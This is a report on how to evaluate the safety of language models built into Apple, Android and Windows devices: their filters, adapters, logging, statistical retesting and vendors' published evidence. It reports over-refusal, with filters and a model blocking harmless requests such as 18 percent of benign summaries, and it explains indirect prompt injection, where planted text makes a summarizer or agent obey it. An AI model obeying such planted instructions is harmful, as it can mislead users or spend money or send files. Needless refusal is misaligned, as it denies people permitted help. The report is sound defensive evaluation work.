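# Evaluating the safety of small AI models built into phone and computer operating systems

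## How a language model is built into an operating system

Apple, Google and Microsoft each build a general-purpose language model into their operating systems. The model runs on the user's own phone or computer, and many functions share it. It summarizes messages, rewrites drafts, turns unstructured text into tables, answers requests from apps and, increasingly, helps carry out tasks such as booking tickets. In this report, a "system model" is a model of this kind, and a "feature" is a finished function that people use, such as notification summaries.

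A safety evaluation of a system model tries to establish what harm the model can do, how often, and under what conditions. Outside evaluators need to know which components the vendor has put between the user and the model, because a test usually exercises all of them at once.

### The parts

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts over a vast quantity of text until the predictions are good. The largest models in data centres have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, while those that ship with phones and PCs have roughly 2 to 20 billion.

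At 16 bits each, a common format, 3 billion parameters fill 6 gigabytes, and a phone may have only 8 gigabytes of working memory for everything it does. Vendors therefore quantize the model, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 2 bits each, the same parameters fit into about 0.75 gigabytes, but each can take only four different values instead of 65,536. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Li, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2-bit scheme for Apple's previous on-device model. Rounding the parameters this coarsely after training would damage the model, so Apple rounds them during training, which lets them adjust to it.

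A model of this size cannot be equally good at every task, so vendors specialize it with adapters. An adapter is a small set of weights added to the model without changing the shared ones. Google and Microsoft both use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, if a table of weights W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. LoRA adds two smaller tables, B (3,000 by 16) and A (16 by 3,000), and the device computes with W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold 96,000 numbers, about 1 percent as many as W. A phone can therefore keep one base model and swap in a different adapter for each task.

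The last part is the safety filter, a separate check that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as harmful. Apple calls it a guardrail and Microsoft calls it content moderation. A model may refuse a request because its training made refusal likely, or it may produce an answer that the filter then blocks. These are easy to confuse because the user sees no answer either way, but for an evaluator they are findings about different parts of the system.

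### Why the vendor supplies one model for everything

The most obvious reason to share one model between apps is to save space. The smaller of the two open models on which Google based its newest system model takes up 4.2 gigabytes, according to Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026). Ten apps that each brought their own copy would use 42 gigabytes. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* explains that apps can use the shared copy already on the phone instead of downloading their own. The operating system also updates the model and manages its use of the phone's specialized chips, and nobody pays for a server.

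The other selling point is privacy. The operating system can give an app the model's output without showing the app the data used to produce it. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, give the example of a keyboard that suggests replies. If the keyboard generated the suggestions itself, it would need to see the conversation. On Android, code inside a protected area of the system sees the conversation, gets suggestions from the model and passes only those to the keyboard.

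Because apps share the base model, a weakness in it reaches every app that calls it, and so does every change the vendor makes. Google's terms make developers solely responsible for the safety of their apps' user experience, even though developers neither trained the model nor choose when it changes. Mac users have less control over Apple's AI features than they once did. MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026) includes a notice that macOS 27 removed the single switch for turning these features off, and that someone has written a free tool that disables them and deletes the models, freeing more than 12 gigabytes.

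### The path of one request

Suppose someone has typed a curt message to a landlord in an Android app and taps a button to make it more polite. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a page for developers, sets out what happens next, in this order:

1. The app passes the message to AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, Google's system model. The app never handles the weights.
2. An input filter checks the text. A harmful message can end the request here.
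3. AICore applies the configuration for this feature. The app supplied only a message and a tone, so the instructions that turn these into a rewriting task come from Google, and the user does not see them.
4. The base model, with the adapter for the task, generates a new version of the message.
5. An output filter checks that version.
6. The app receives the text and shows it. AICore keeps no record of what went in or came out.

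Zhang and Couque write that Google trains Gemini Nano itself with safety in mind, adds task-specific safety examples, where applicable, when it trains an adapter, and treats the filters as a final safeguard. Any of these measures may contribute to a harmless output, and evaluators cannot tell which did from the output alone.

Windows works in much the same way, except that an app's developer can adjust the filter. According to Microsoft's information card for Phi Silica, the Windows system model, developers can set how severe a text must be before the filter blocks it, separately for each category of harm and for prompts and answers. Content at the highest severity is always blocked. The sample code in Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica*, for example, sets the permitted level of violence in the prompt to the minimum. These settings matter to a tester because two apps on the same PC,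 using the same model, can block different things.

A request may also leave the device. Apple sends tasks that are too large for the phone to Private Cloud Compute, its own server system, which runs different, larger models. On Android, the app's developer can choose where requests run. Shi (2026), in *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences*, lists four settings: prefer the device, prefer the cloud, use only the device, or use only the cloud. Windows Central's *Hello Hybrid intelligence PCs* reports that the Copilot app on Windows 11 will also divide tasks between local and cloud models. In October 2026, Microsoft expected to release these features over the following months. With any of these systems, a tester can send the same prompt twice and get answers from two different models.

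### The three systems in late 2026

The sizes below come from Apple's description of its models, from Android Authority, and from Al-Joundi (2026), in *Microsoft Aion Instruct*.

| Operating system | Model | Parameters | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | In use |
| Apple | AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion stored, 1 to 4 billion active | In use on devices with more memory |
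| Android | Gemini Nano 4, Fast and Full | effective 2 billion and 4 billion | In use on the newest phones |
| Windows | Phi Silica | 3.8 billion | In use, about to be replaced |
| Windows | Aion Instruct | 2.3 billion | Due for general release in late January 2027 |

Apple built its current models, the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM), with Google and announced them in June 2026. AFM 3 Core handles most on-device work. AFM 3 Core Advanced is too large for a phone's working memory, so the device keeps it in flash storage and loads only some of its weights for each prompt. Three more models run on Private Cloud Compute: a general model, an image model, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which Apple uses for complex reasoning and tool use. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, where Apple says the same privacy guarantees apply. A test of the on-device model is therefore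 less likely to cover Apple's more ambitious features.

Apple released these models to the public with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026. Tom's Guide's *Your phone may run iOS 27, but only these devices run everything* counts 33 iPhone models that can install iOS 27. Of these, 15 can run Apple's AI features, and six have the 12 gigabytes of memory that AFM 3 Core Advanced needs. On those six, the larger model powers Siri's more expressive voices and a better dictation system. Most owners of a supported iPhone have only the 3-billion-parameter model on their device.

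Android varies more, since many companies make the phones. *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) reported that Gemini Nano, counting every version, was on more than 140 million devices in April 2026. Gemini Nano 4 reached its first phones that summer, with Samsung's new foldables, as Android Authority's *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables* (2026) reported in July. By late August, Google listed seven phones with Nano 4, four from its own Pixel 11 series and three from Samsung, according to Li, in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*. The list doesn't show how many people use Nano 4, and nearly all of the 140 million devices had an older version. Google's developer pages list nano-v2 for phones such as the Pixel 9, and nano-v3 for the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26.

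Gemini Nano 4 is unusually open to inspection in one respect, because Google based it on Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models that anyone can download and run. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, the two preview versions, Nano 4 Fast and Nano 4 Full, come from the Gemma models named E2B and E4B, respectively.

Google has built a set of features called Gemini Intelligence on top of Gemini Nano. One of them operates apps on the user's behalf and worked with more than 40 apps by August. According to Android Authority, Nano 4 powers this feature on the Samsung phones, where it can order food and book tickets. In November, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that Google was extending the set to more phones, including the Pixel 10. Google requires only nano-v3 for Gemini Intelligence, so a tester cannot tell from the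 feature name which model a phone runs.

Microsoft is replacing Phi Silica, the language model built into Windows, with Aion Instruct. Phi Silica runs on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip designed for AI work, and since June 2026 it has also run, experimentally, on PCs with recent Nvidia graphics cards. *Microsoft is killing the Copilot+ PC advantage* (Windows Latest, 2026) explains that on those PCs, an app that needs the model can have Windows Update download it. Aion Instruct was due to reach volunteers who test early versions of Windows in late November. It is smaller than Phi Silica but accepts much longer inputs, 32,000 tokens against 3,500, or very roughly 24,000 English words against 2,600. The longer limit is a mixed gain for safety, because Aion Instruct can take in a whole report where Phi Silica would have lost the end, but a whole report has more places to hide something harmful.

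Microsoft has also announced a larger local model, Aion 1.0 Plan, which has 14 billion parameters and can operate other software. After Microsoft's Build conference in 2026, the consultancy EPC Group said the model was coming "in the months ahead".

### What can go wrong

The most familiar risk is harmful content, such as text that promotes hatred or encourages suicide. Microsoft's filter sorts this content into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Apple uses its own list of sensitive subjects and employs native speakers of the languages it supports to try to provoke bad output, a practice known as red teaming.

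False or biased output probably affects more people than deliberate misuse does, because it can occur without anyone intending harm. A summary can reverse the meaning of a message, and a rewriting tool can give a woman's job application a meeker tone than a man's. Microsoft warns of overreliance, where people accept a wrong answer because the error is hard to spot, and uses a doctor as an example. Small models make errors on simple questions. When Android Authority's reviewer asked three versions of Gemini Nano how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", all three got it wrong, though Nano 4 Full got it right once he capitalized the R. If capitalizing a letter can change the result, evaluators need to test more than one phrasing of a prompt.

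A language model may also obey instructions planted in the text it processes, a problem security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The model receives the vendor's instructions and the email it is supposed to summarize as one run of text. If the email contains a sentence such as "tell the reader to call this number at once", the model may act on it as though the vendor had written it. The damage depends on what the feature can do. A summarizer can mislead its reader, while a feature that operates apps could spend money or send a file to a stranger. A filter that looks for hate, sex, violence and self-harm offers little protection, because an instruction such as "forward this to the following address" contains no such content.

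Leakage of personal data means that something private reaches a person, an app or a server that should not have it. This can easily happen through the system model because it handles messages and files from all over the device. Google's defences are substantial. AICore processes requests from one app at a time, keeps them apart and has no direct connection to the internet. These measures limit how data moves, but they do not control what an answer contains. A suggested reply can mention a medical appointment from the user's messages without breaching any of these defences, and the information leaks if the user sends the reply without noticing.

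Finally, the safety filter can reject harmless requests (false blocks). Microsoft concedes that its filter may stop text that merely resembles a sensitive topic. Someone who wants help wording a message to a suicidal friend, or a summary of a news report about a murder, may get nothing. An evaluation has to count false blocks as well as harmful content that gets through, because a filter that blocked everything would stop all harmful content but make the feature useless.

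### How this differs from testing a chatbot

People who test chatbots look for most of the same harms, but they work under easier conditions. A chatbot's maker also writes hidden instructions and runs filters, yet a tester can type into the same box as any customer and see what the customer sees. With a system model, the vendor chooses the instructions, the filters, the adapters behind its own features and the date of each update. Microsoft, for example, installs new versions of Phi Silica automatically. Testers also have only partial access. The programming framework that Apple (2025) opened to app developers reaches the on-device model, but a prompt sent that way does not pass through the feature that summarizes a user's notifications. Researchers have no store of real requests from which to learn what usually goes wrong, because AICore keeps no record of requests and Apple promises that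 Private Cloud Compute does not store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. The output also often appears without a prompt from the user. In a notification summary, the phone automatically condenses someone else's words, and the person who glances at the screen may never open the original.

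## Fixing what is under test, and retesting after updates

A published failure rate for "Apple's on-device model" or "Gemini Nano" may describe any of three things. The base model is the shared set of weights, without a safety filter or task adapter. The developer version, which apps reach through the vendor's official programming interface, is the same weights behind a safety filter. The finished feature adds the vendor's instructions, often an adapter, and rules about which text goes in and where the answer appears. Outsiders can rarely run the base model of a closed system, so they mostly test the developer version, and readers can easily mistake the results for measurements of the features people use.

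### Why results do not carry over

Google has published scores showing how much a feature's performance can differ from that of its base model. *On-device GenAI APIs as part of ML Kit* (Chang, Yan and Darra, 2025) compares Gemini Nano alone with Google's single-task interfaces built on it, each with its own adapter and settings. On English summarization, the base model scored 77.2 and the summarization interface 92.1. The gap was smaller for proofreading (84.3 against 90.2), rewriting (79.5 against 84.1) and describing images (86.9 against 92.3). The summarization score partly reflects whether the summary's facts match the original, so a tester who prompted only the base model would have attributed mistakes to the feature that the adapter removes. These scores measure quality, and the interfaces could do worse than the base model on harmful output, because a model trained to rewrite whatever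 it receives may become less likely to refuse.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) asked the developer version of Apple's model to summarize 310 harmless texts, and it refused 57, or 18 percent. Apple's published summarization results come from a private adapter that outside developers cannot call, and Pandey and colleagues argue that such results do not transfer to the developer version. The 18 percent refusal rate is a problem for developers building summarizers on Apple's interface, but it does not transfer to Apple's own summarization feature, which uses a different adapter, may use different filter settings, and so could refuse far less often.

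*Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) instead tested a finished feature, the rewrite, friendly, professional and concise options in Apple's built-in editor. A test like that measures what people actually get. But if the output is bad, the tester cannot tell whether the model, the instructions or the adapter is at fault, and so cannot predict how other features on the same model will behave.

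Some products don't fit neatly into any of the three descriptions. Google's summarization interface, for example, is nearly a complete feature, but the app chooses the text and displays the answer. An evaluator testing it has to list which parts the test covers, because a category name wouldn't make that clear.

### The feature boundary

Chung and Badhe (2026) describe how to make that list in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*. Their audit covers privacy controls, not harmful output, but its first step suits any test of a system model. The evaluator picks one concrete task, such as summarizing a meeting from selected emails and then offering to send a follow-up. The evaluator then writes down everything the task depends on: the sources it may read, the calls to the model, what it stores, the tools it can use, the ways data can leave the device, the logs, and the updates that could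 change any of these. Chung and Badhe call the result the feature boundary.

Fixing what is under test comes before any testing, because a clean result means little without it. Chung and Badhe imagine a meeting assistant that may read selected work messages but no personal mail. The tester plants a marker, "orchid-17", in the personal mail and looks for it over 12 runs. If the marker never appears, they would still call the result inconclusive unless the tester had decided in advance what the runs had to cover. Their caution is reasonable, because an assistant that leaked the marker in 22 percent of runs would still get through 12 runs without a leak about one time in 20.

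The evaluator gives each unscored path a status. A path is "adjacent" if the feature can reach it but it belongs to another boundary, which the evaluator names, such as that of an outside mail service that receives the follow-up. A path is "undetermined" if it exists, or may exist, and the evidence does not settle what happens on it. A path is "not applicable" only if the evaluator has evidence that it is absent. An adjacent path that matters to the task blocks any verdict on the whole task until someone has evaluated it, and an undetermined one makes the whole verdict undetermined. A vendor therefore cannot improve the verdict on a task by drawing the boundary around only the part that works.

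Chung and Badhe then rate the controls inside the boundary on five dimensions, D1 to D5, at levels from 0 to 3. Levels 2 and 3 each include the requirements of the level below. In the table, "fallback" means handing a request to a server.

| Dimension | Level 1: nominal | Level 2: feature-specific | Level 3: robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: data and context access | A stated limit on requests or recipients, or broad permissions | Limits for each task, with active sources visible | Enforced limits, redaction, logs of where data came from, evidence of denied sources |
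| D2: contextual boundary and inference restraint | A coarse limit on who has access, or a general safety statement | Labels for areas of life, retrieval budgets, checks on sensitive output | Default denial of use across areas, tests that the system suppresses needless sensitive inferences |
| D3: memory and retention | A known store, a delete control, or a broad promise to keep nothing | An inventory of stores with retention classes, or a specified way of keeping nothing | Enforced limits on what enters memory, deletion that reaches summaries and indexes, audits |
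| D4: tools and fallback | Confirmation or a policy notice for a declared action or route | A notice at the time, covering tool use, fallback and the influence of sensitive sources | A control that blocks out-of-scope disclosure and keeps logs |
| D5: accountability, user agency and change | A named owner, or a specific promise of recourse or review of changes | A named owner, logs, review before changes, and recourse | Independent review, regression tests after updates, documented rollback, a way to contest decisions |

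Level 0 requires positive evidence that a control is missing or that the facts contradict it. If a vendor's documents don't mention the control, the rating is undetermined. If the parts of a dimension have different levels, the dimension gets the lowest one.

The rating also depends on the kind of evidence. A policy statement is E1. A description of a feature's design, or a configuration that someone can inspect, is E2. A record of the system running, or a completed evaluation of limited scope, is E3. A full validation package is E4. It includes tests of things the system should refuse, a statement of coverage and uncertainty, and repeat tests after changes. Level 1 needs at least E1, level 2 at least E2, and level 3 needs E4. A published log format therefore stays at E2 until someone produces a log.

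### What the vendors' documents support

Chung and Badhe applied the method to four systems, using 24 public documents. One is Recall, a Windows feature that takes snapshots of the screen and indexes them so the user can search past activity. UD stands for undetermined.

| System | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models, 2025 text-only developer interface | 1 | 1 | 1 | UD | UD |
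| Apple Private Cloud Compute, single requests | 1 | 1 | 2 | UD | 1 |
| Android AICore and Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | UD | UD |
| Microsoft Recall, snapshots and index | 1 | 1 | 2 | UD | 1 |

No vendor could reach Level 3, because public documents contain no E4 evidence. The 1s in the first two columns mean that each vendor describes coarse limits, such as keeping one app's requests apart from another's, but doesn't show that a feature reads only what its task needs. D4 is undetermined for every vendor because it is unclear from their documents whether people receive a proper notice when a request uses a tool or leaves the device. The D4 column is probably the most useful to an evaluator, because it shows what to ask the vendors for.

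The numbers can't be used to rank the systems. Private Cloud Compute and Recall have identical rows, but Apple specifies that its servers keep nothing from a request, while Recall is designed to store data and gets its 2 for listing what it stores and for how long. The accountability ratings also rest on different evidence. An outside examination of how Apple provisions its servers counts as E3 on that point only, while Recall has only design documents.

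Chung and Badhe ran no tests on any device. They chose the four cases to illustrate different kinds of boundary and refined the rules on those same cases, so nobody knows yet how well the method works on other cases. One of them and a colleague rated the systems separately and agreed on 19 of 20 items. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because 12 of those items belong to D1, D2 and D4, where all four systems got the same rating, and because the author who rated the systems had also designed the rubric.

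Chung and Badhe both work for Google, as does the colleague. The ratings don't obviously favour Google. AICore does no better than Private Cloud Compute or Recall, and the one disagreement, over AICore's accountability, ended with the less favourable label. It is harder to rule out bias in the choice of cases, which includes Apple's server system but leaves out Google's own, Private AI Compute, although Google has published its architecture and a security firm has reviewed it. Chung and Badhe acknowledge that this limits comparison between vendors. The entry for Apple Foundation Models describes the 2025 interface, which lacked the server option Apple has since given developers.

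Someone testing for harmful output can reuse the boundary, the statuses and the evidence grades, but not the levels, because a feature could reach level 3 on all five dimensions and still generate cruel text.

### The other models on the device

A test boundary that lists only the language model usually leaves out too much. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) is a census of the task-specific models that Apple ships in its operating systems. It counted 1,137 artifacts from eight sources: system images for iPhone, iPad, Mac and Apple TV, an old iPhone X, and a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. That total includes loose data files and many copies of the same model on different platforms, so the number of distinct models is much smaller. The virtual iPhone, which gives a better idea of what one device holds, had 320 model files in 54 groups, though a physical phone,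 or one on iOS 27, may differ.

Most of these models have little to do with text. The largest group, 32 models, handles voice, and others rank search results, manage the battery or recognize sounds. But six filter text messages, six help sort mail and ten suggest people. Any of these could affect a test that begins with an incoming message. For example, the language model is not at fault if the user never sees a summary of a message because a small classifier misfiled it.

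Agyemang and colleagues describe three ways such models reach a device. Some are part of the operating system and change only when it does. Others arrive through an A/B testing mechanism, which can send different variants to different devices without a system update. The rest download on demand. Two iPhones with the same system build can therefore hold different models, and the models on one iPhone can change within a day. One such change happened during the census, when a Brazilian Portuguese message filter failed to load on the virtual iPhone in one session because a file it needed was missing, but worked in a later session after the file had arrived.

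Windows also splits its AI into several components. Notebookcheck, a computer review site, found nine on Microsoft's delivery list in 2026 and reported that the update that made one of them removable also changed four others.

### What to record

The device now matters more than it used to. Until iOS 27, Apple used the same on-device language model on every supported device, according to an Apple employee in the forum thread *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*. In another thread, *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a developer describes running the same 50 cases on an iPhone 17 Pro Max and an iPhone 16, with the same test version of iOS 27, app and prompts. The iPhone 17 Pro Max completed 49 cases and the iPhone 16 completed 30. The model on the iPhone 16 called the app's tool 222 times, compared with 67 on the other phone, and some runs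 failed because they exceeded the model's input limit. An Apple employee confirmed that the phones run different models, AFM 3 Core Advanced and AFM 3 Core.

An app can check which model variant it is using through Apple's interface, and a tester should log the result. In *Use different model in foundation model*, an Apple employee suggests inferring the variant from the input limit, since a limit of 4,000 tokens indicates the smaller model. But the developer with the two phones at first saw a limit of about 4,000 on both, and found the difference only after checking the variant. Nobody outside Apple can choose the model, because the device and the system version determine it.

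The next thing to record is the system build, because the model can change with it. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel*, a page of developer documentation, lists three versions of the model so far, one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not log the build or the system version, which weakens one of their findings. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, version 26.4 brought a new model and also changed the guardrails to reduce how much harmless content they block. Readers of the August 2026 paper cannot tell whether Apple's system refused 18 percent of harmless texts before or after that change. The security company CyCraft kept a better record in *A First Look* (2025), which gives the computer (a MacBook Pro with an M1 chip), the system (macOS 26.0 Beta 1) and the date (June 21), so readers can see that the results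 concern a pre-release version.

On Android, an app can request the name of the Gemini Nano version, but the name may not fully identify what is being tested. According to the Android Developers Blog (2025), Google reassesses its task interfaces for each version of the model and trains new adapters where needed, so the adapter may change along with the weights. On Apple devices, an adapter similarly has to match the version of the base model, as Li and colleagues explain.

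Microsoft updates Phi Silica separately from Windows, so the Windows version does not identify the model. Microsoft also issues different packages for different processors. *KB5090933* covers the package for AMD chips, and *KB5096568* (2026) covers version 1.2605.856.0 for Qualcomm chips. The notes describe the contents only as "improvements". The tester can find the version number in the update history under Settings. Microsoft's *AI components release information* lists Phi Silica updates on April 25, May 28 and June 26, 2025, so a test result can quickly become outdated. The June 26 packages carried two different version numbers.

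Language and region can change which parts of the system run. Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple's message filter for Indian English takes ordinary text, while the one for US English has a different architecture and needs the text in another form. An unsupported language setting can also produce a false finding. In *guardrail error xcode 26* (2025), a developer with such a setting received an error stating that the prompt might contain "sensitive or unsafe content". The error's details showed that the system could not find the files for its safety model. A tester who logged only the main error message would have wrongly recorded that the prompt was blocked.

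Testers should record settings such as the filter's strictness, the exact instructions, and the sampling method. By default, Apple's model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers can switch to greedy sampling, which always takes the likeliest token. In a 2025 talk that Nonstrict transcribed, Apple explained that greedy sampling gives the same output for the same prompt only if the session is in the same state and the model version has not changed. A tester should therefore start a new session for each prompt. Greedy sampling makes results easier to compare, but users get the default setting, and a rare harmful answer may appear only under that setting, so both are worth running.

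Finally, the record needs to include the date and whether the device or a server answered. If a feature works offline, the simplest way to prove that the device answered is to run the test with the network disconnected.

### Retesting after an update

A tester has to save the old model's results before the update, because that model may be unavailable afterward. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells developers to record outputs in advance because Apple includes the older model only in its beta program. Keeping a spare device on the old version is even better, because the tester can run new prompts on the old model later. The new run should use the same prompts, settings and grading rules, and graders should not know which version produced each answer.

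Sometimes the change is obvious. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a developer reports that code that worked in beta 2 began to fail, and an Apple engineer identifies the error as a guardrail violation. Most changes are smaller, and the tester has to distinguish them from random variation.

Suppose a tester runs 500 prompts before and after an update. Forty fail before and 52 fail after, as follows.

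| | Pass after | Fail after |
|---|---|---|
| Pass before | 440 | 20 |
| Fail before | 8 | 32 |

A test that treats these as two unrelated samples, 40 failures in 500 against 52 in 500, gives a p-value of about 0.19, which is weak evidence of any change. That wastes what the tester knows, because the prompts are the same. The 472 prompts with the same result both times reveal nothing about the direction of change. The other 28 do. If the update made no difference, each of them was as likely to be a new pass as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 8 or fewer new passes in 28 tosses is

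[C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,8)] / 2²⁸ = 4,791,323 / 268,435,456 ≈ 0.018,

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 28. A split this lopsided in either direction is twice as likely, so p is about 0.036. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The failure rate rose by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 4.5, so the update probably made things worse, by an amount that could be trivial or serious.

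The test still works with random sampling because chance flips are equally likely in both directions, but these flips add noise and can hide a real change. The test also assumes that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one question are not, and they provide closer to one prompt's worth of evidence than ten. Testing ten kinds of harm separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. If nothing has really changed, there is up to a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten independent tests will give a p-value below 0.05.

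An update can change many results and still produce a high p-value. If 14 prompts newly fail and 14 newly pass, p is 1, although 28 results changed. Pandey and colleagues also got a p of 1 when they switched Apple's filter to its more permissive setting, but only one of 304 items changed, which is good evidence that the setting hardly mattered for those texts. Reports should therefore give the number of changed items alongside the p-value. Someone should also read the changed items, because a single new answer that encourages suicide matters more than a dozen clumsy summaries, whatever the p-value.

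Even a clear result applies to the update as a whole. Version 26.4 changed both Apple's model and its guardrails, so a tester can't tell which caused a drop in refusals without having logged whether each refusal came as an ordinary answer or a filter error.

For features that send data elsewhere, Chung and Badhe propose a different way to compare one build with the next. The tester keeps the task, region and policy fixed, lists every recipient that first appears in the new build, and checks whether the user got a notice and whether anyone reviewed the change. If a device returns no data, the tester reports the result as missing, not as safe.

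### A record for a message-summary test

The record below is for an imaginary test of Google's summarization interface, which accepts conversations as well as articles. The tester has written a small Android app that passes invented conversations to the interface and saves the output.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does a summary contradict the messages, or break the attached safety policy? |
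| Object | Google's summarization interface: Gemini Nano, Google's adapter and settings, input and output filters |
| Outside the test | Summaries in Google's or Samsung's own apps |
| Who could cause harm | A sender who controls only the text of a message |
| Device | One Pixel 10, reset before the test, with a new account |
| System build | Full Android build number, copied from Settings before and after each batch |
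| Model version | nano-v3, as the interface reports it before and after each batch |
| Adapter and filter versions | Undetermined; the log gives the versions of AICore and the app's ML Kit library instead |
| Region and language | United States; phone, interface and messages all in US English |
| Settings | Input type: conversation. Output: one bullet point. All others at default |
| Sources | 500 invented conversations of two to six people, each under 4,000 tokens; no access to real messages |
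| Stores | The test app's log. Google states that AICore keeps nothing (E2); this test does not check it |
| Tools | Not applicable: the app's code only saves the returned text |
| Route | On the device; airplane mode on during every batch, after all downloads finish |
| Adjacent paths | The messaging app that would choose the messages and display the summary; the service that delivers model updates |
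| Outcomes | Summary, filter block, other error. "Busy" errors, which mean that the app has exceeded its quota, lead to a later retry and do not count as blocks |
| Repeats | All 500 conversations on two consecutive days, to measure variation without an update |
| Grading | Two people with written rules, neither of whom knows the date or version; a third settles disagreements |
| Dates | December 1 and 2, 2026 |
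| Next test | After any change to the build, model name, AICore or ML Kit library, and otherwise monthly |

The undetermined entry is the weak point because the phone can download the summarization adapter separately from Gemini Nano, as the sample code from Chang and colleagues shows. If the failure rate jumps in January while the build and the model name stay the same, a new adapter or filter is a likely cause, but only Google can confirm it. The monthly retest is meant to catch such changes.

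## Reading the vendor's own safety evidence

A vendor can test things that an outsider has to mark as undetermined. It can run the base model without the filter, the filter without the model, and the finished feature with a known adapter, so its own results ought to be the best evidence about a system model's safety. Apple, Microsoft and Google have published very little of this evidence. Apple published violation rates (the share of test prompts whose answers broke a safety policy) in 2024, but for a model that is now two generations old. The later documents mostly describe the companies' test methods rather than the results.

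### Apple

When Apple (2024) announced its first system models, it reported testing them with adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad output. It gave the same prompts to open models such as Phi-3-mini and Gemma-7B and to commercial ones such as GPT-4. Apple charted the share of each model's answers that human graders judged to be violations. Its on-device and server models both had lower shares than the models they were compared with.

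The chart combines failures on harmful content, sensitive topics and factuality into a single rate. A factual error could count as a violation, so the rate does not show how many answers were dangerous. The news site Cult of Mac nevertheless took it as a measure of hateful, sexual, violent or illegal output, and reported that Apple's on-device model produced harmful content "nearly half as frequently" as a rival.

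According to the technical report on the same models, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* by Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), Apple sorts sensitive content into 12 categories and 51 subcategories, then writes a safety policy for each feature. It may allow more in a tool that reworks the user's own text than in a feature that adds new content. Over 10 percent of the data used to refine the model was adversarial or concerned safety or sensitive topics, and Apple chose the adversarial part to fit its policy. If the graders applied that policy to every model, Apple's model had an advantage over rivals trained to follow other companies' rules. The chart is therefore better evidence that the model follows Apple's policy than that it is safer in general.

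Apple also tested a different version of the model from the one it shipped. It ran its own models and the open ones at 16 bits per weight, while the model on people's phones averaged 3.7 bits. Gunter and colleagues trained an extra adapter that recovered most of the quality lost in compression. However, compression can change which requests a model refuses even if the model keeps its general abilities.

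One set of results concerns a feature. Apple employees graded summaries of emails, messages and notifications on five points, including harmfulness, and a summary counted as poor if it was poor on any of them. They rated 15.9 percent of the 750 message summaries as poor, so between zero and about 119 could have been harmful. The number was probably near the low end, since a summary could be poor for many other reasons, but the combined score doesn't show how many were harmful. Apple also makes a narrower claim in its post that, for texts chosen to make the summarization adapter fail, "over 99%" of summaries did not make sensitive material more prominent.

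The most useful disclosure for a tester in Gunter and colleagues' report may be that the on-device model tended to obey instructions, or answer questions, in the text it was supposed to summarize. Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. To fix it, they collected examples of such text and had the server model, which did not share the problem, write proper summaries of them. They then added these to the adapter's training data. Their account of the fix does not include how often the problem remained, so a tester should try this attack early.

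The 2025 report by Li and colleagues describes broader testing. Apple assessed the models and each feature before release, using internal and external graders as well as automatic grading, and ran separate evaluations for different languages and regions. External graders have less reason to favour Apple, although they still follow Apple's rules. Testing by feature and language is the right approach, because a filter that works well in English may fail in Turkish. But the report has no set of violation rates like those in the 2024 chart, so readers cannot see which features or languages did badly.

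The figures Apple published in June 2026 for its third generation of models measure preference. In-house graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answer on 45.6 percent of text prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3 percent, with no winner on the other 31.1 percent. They judged whether an answer followed instructions, was truthful and was well presented. Truthfulness matters for safety because false output is a risk, but a model that gave clear, accurate instructions for poisoning someone could do well on all three criteria.

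The June post describes Apple's methods for handling harmful content, including red teaming, safety training in many languages, and filters for particular languages. Apple says its latest models "show significant progress" but gives no rate of harmful responses. It also expected to keep improving the models during the beta period, so even the preference figures may not describe the models it released in September.

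Apple promised a technical report with updated evaluations "later this summer", but as of early December 2026 there is no sign of it. In late October, Simon (2026) noted in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple had published no model card (a developer's description of a model, usually with test results) for AFM 3 Core Advanced. He compiled his own by watching what his Mac did when the model ran, and found that safety filtering uses a separate process with two small models of about 300 million parameters each. Apple could update these without changing the main model, so any future violation rate measured with the filter on would need to state the versions of both the filter and the main model.

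Apple replaced the figures in its 2024 post that July to match the model versions in the technical report, and did the same with its 2025 post. A number quoted from the June version of either post may no longer appear on the page, so evaluators should save dated copies. The online record of the 2024 report by Gunter and colleagues shows a revision on May 27, 2026, but its abstract still describes the 2024 models.

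### Microsoft

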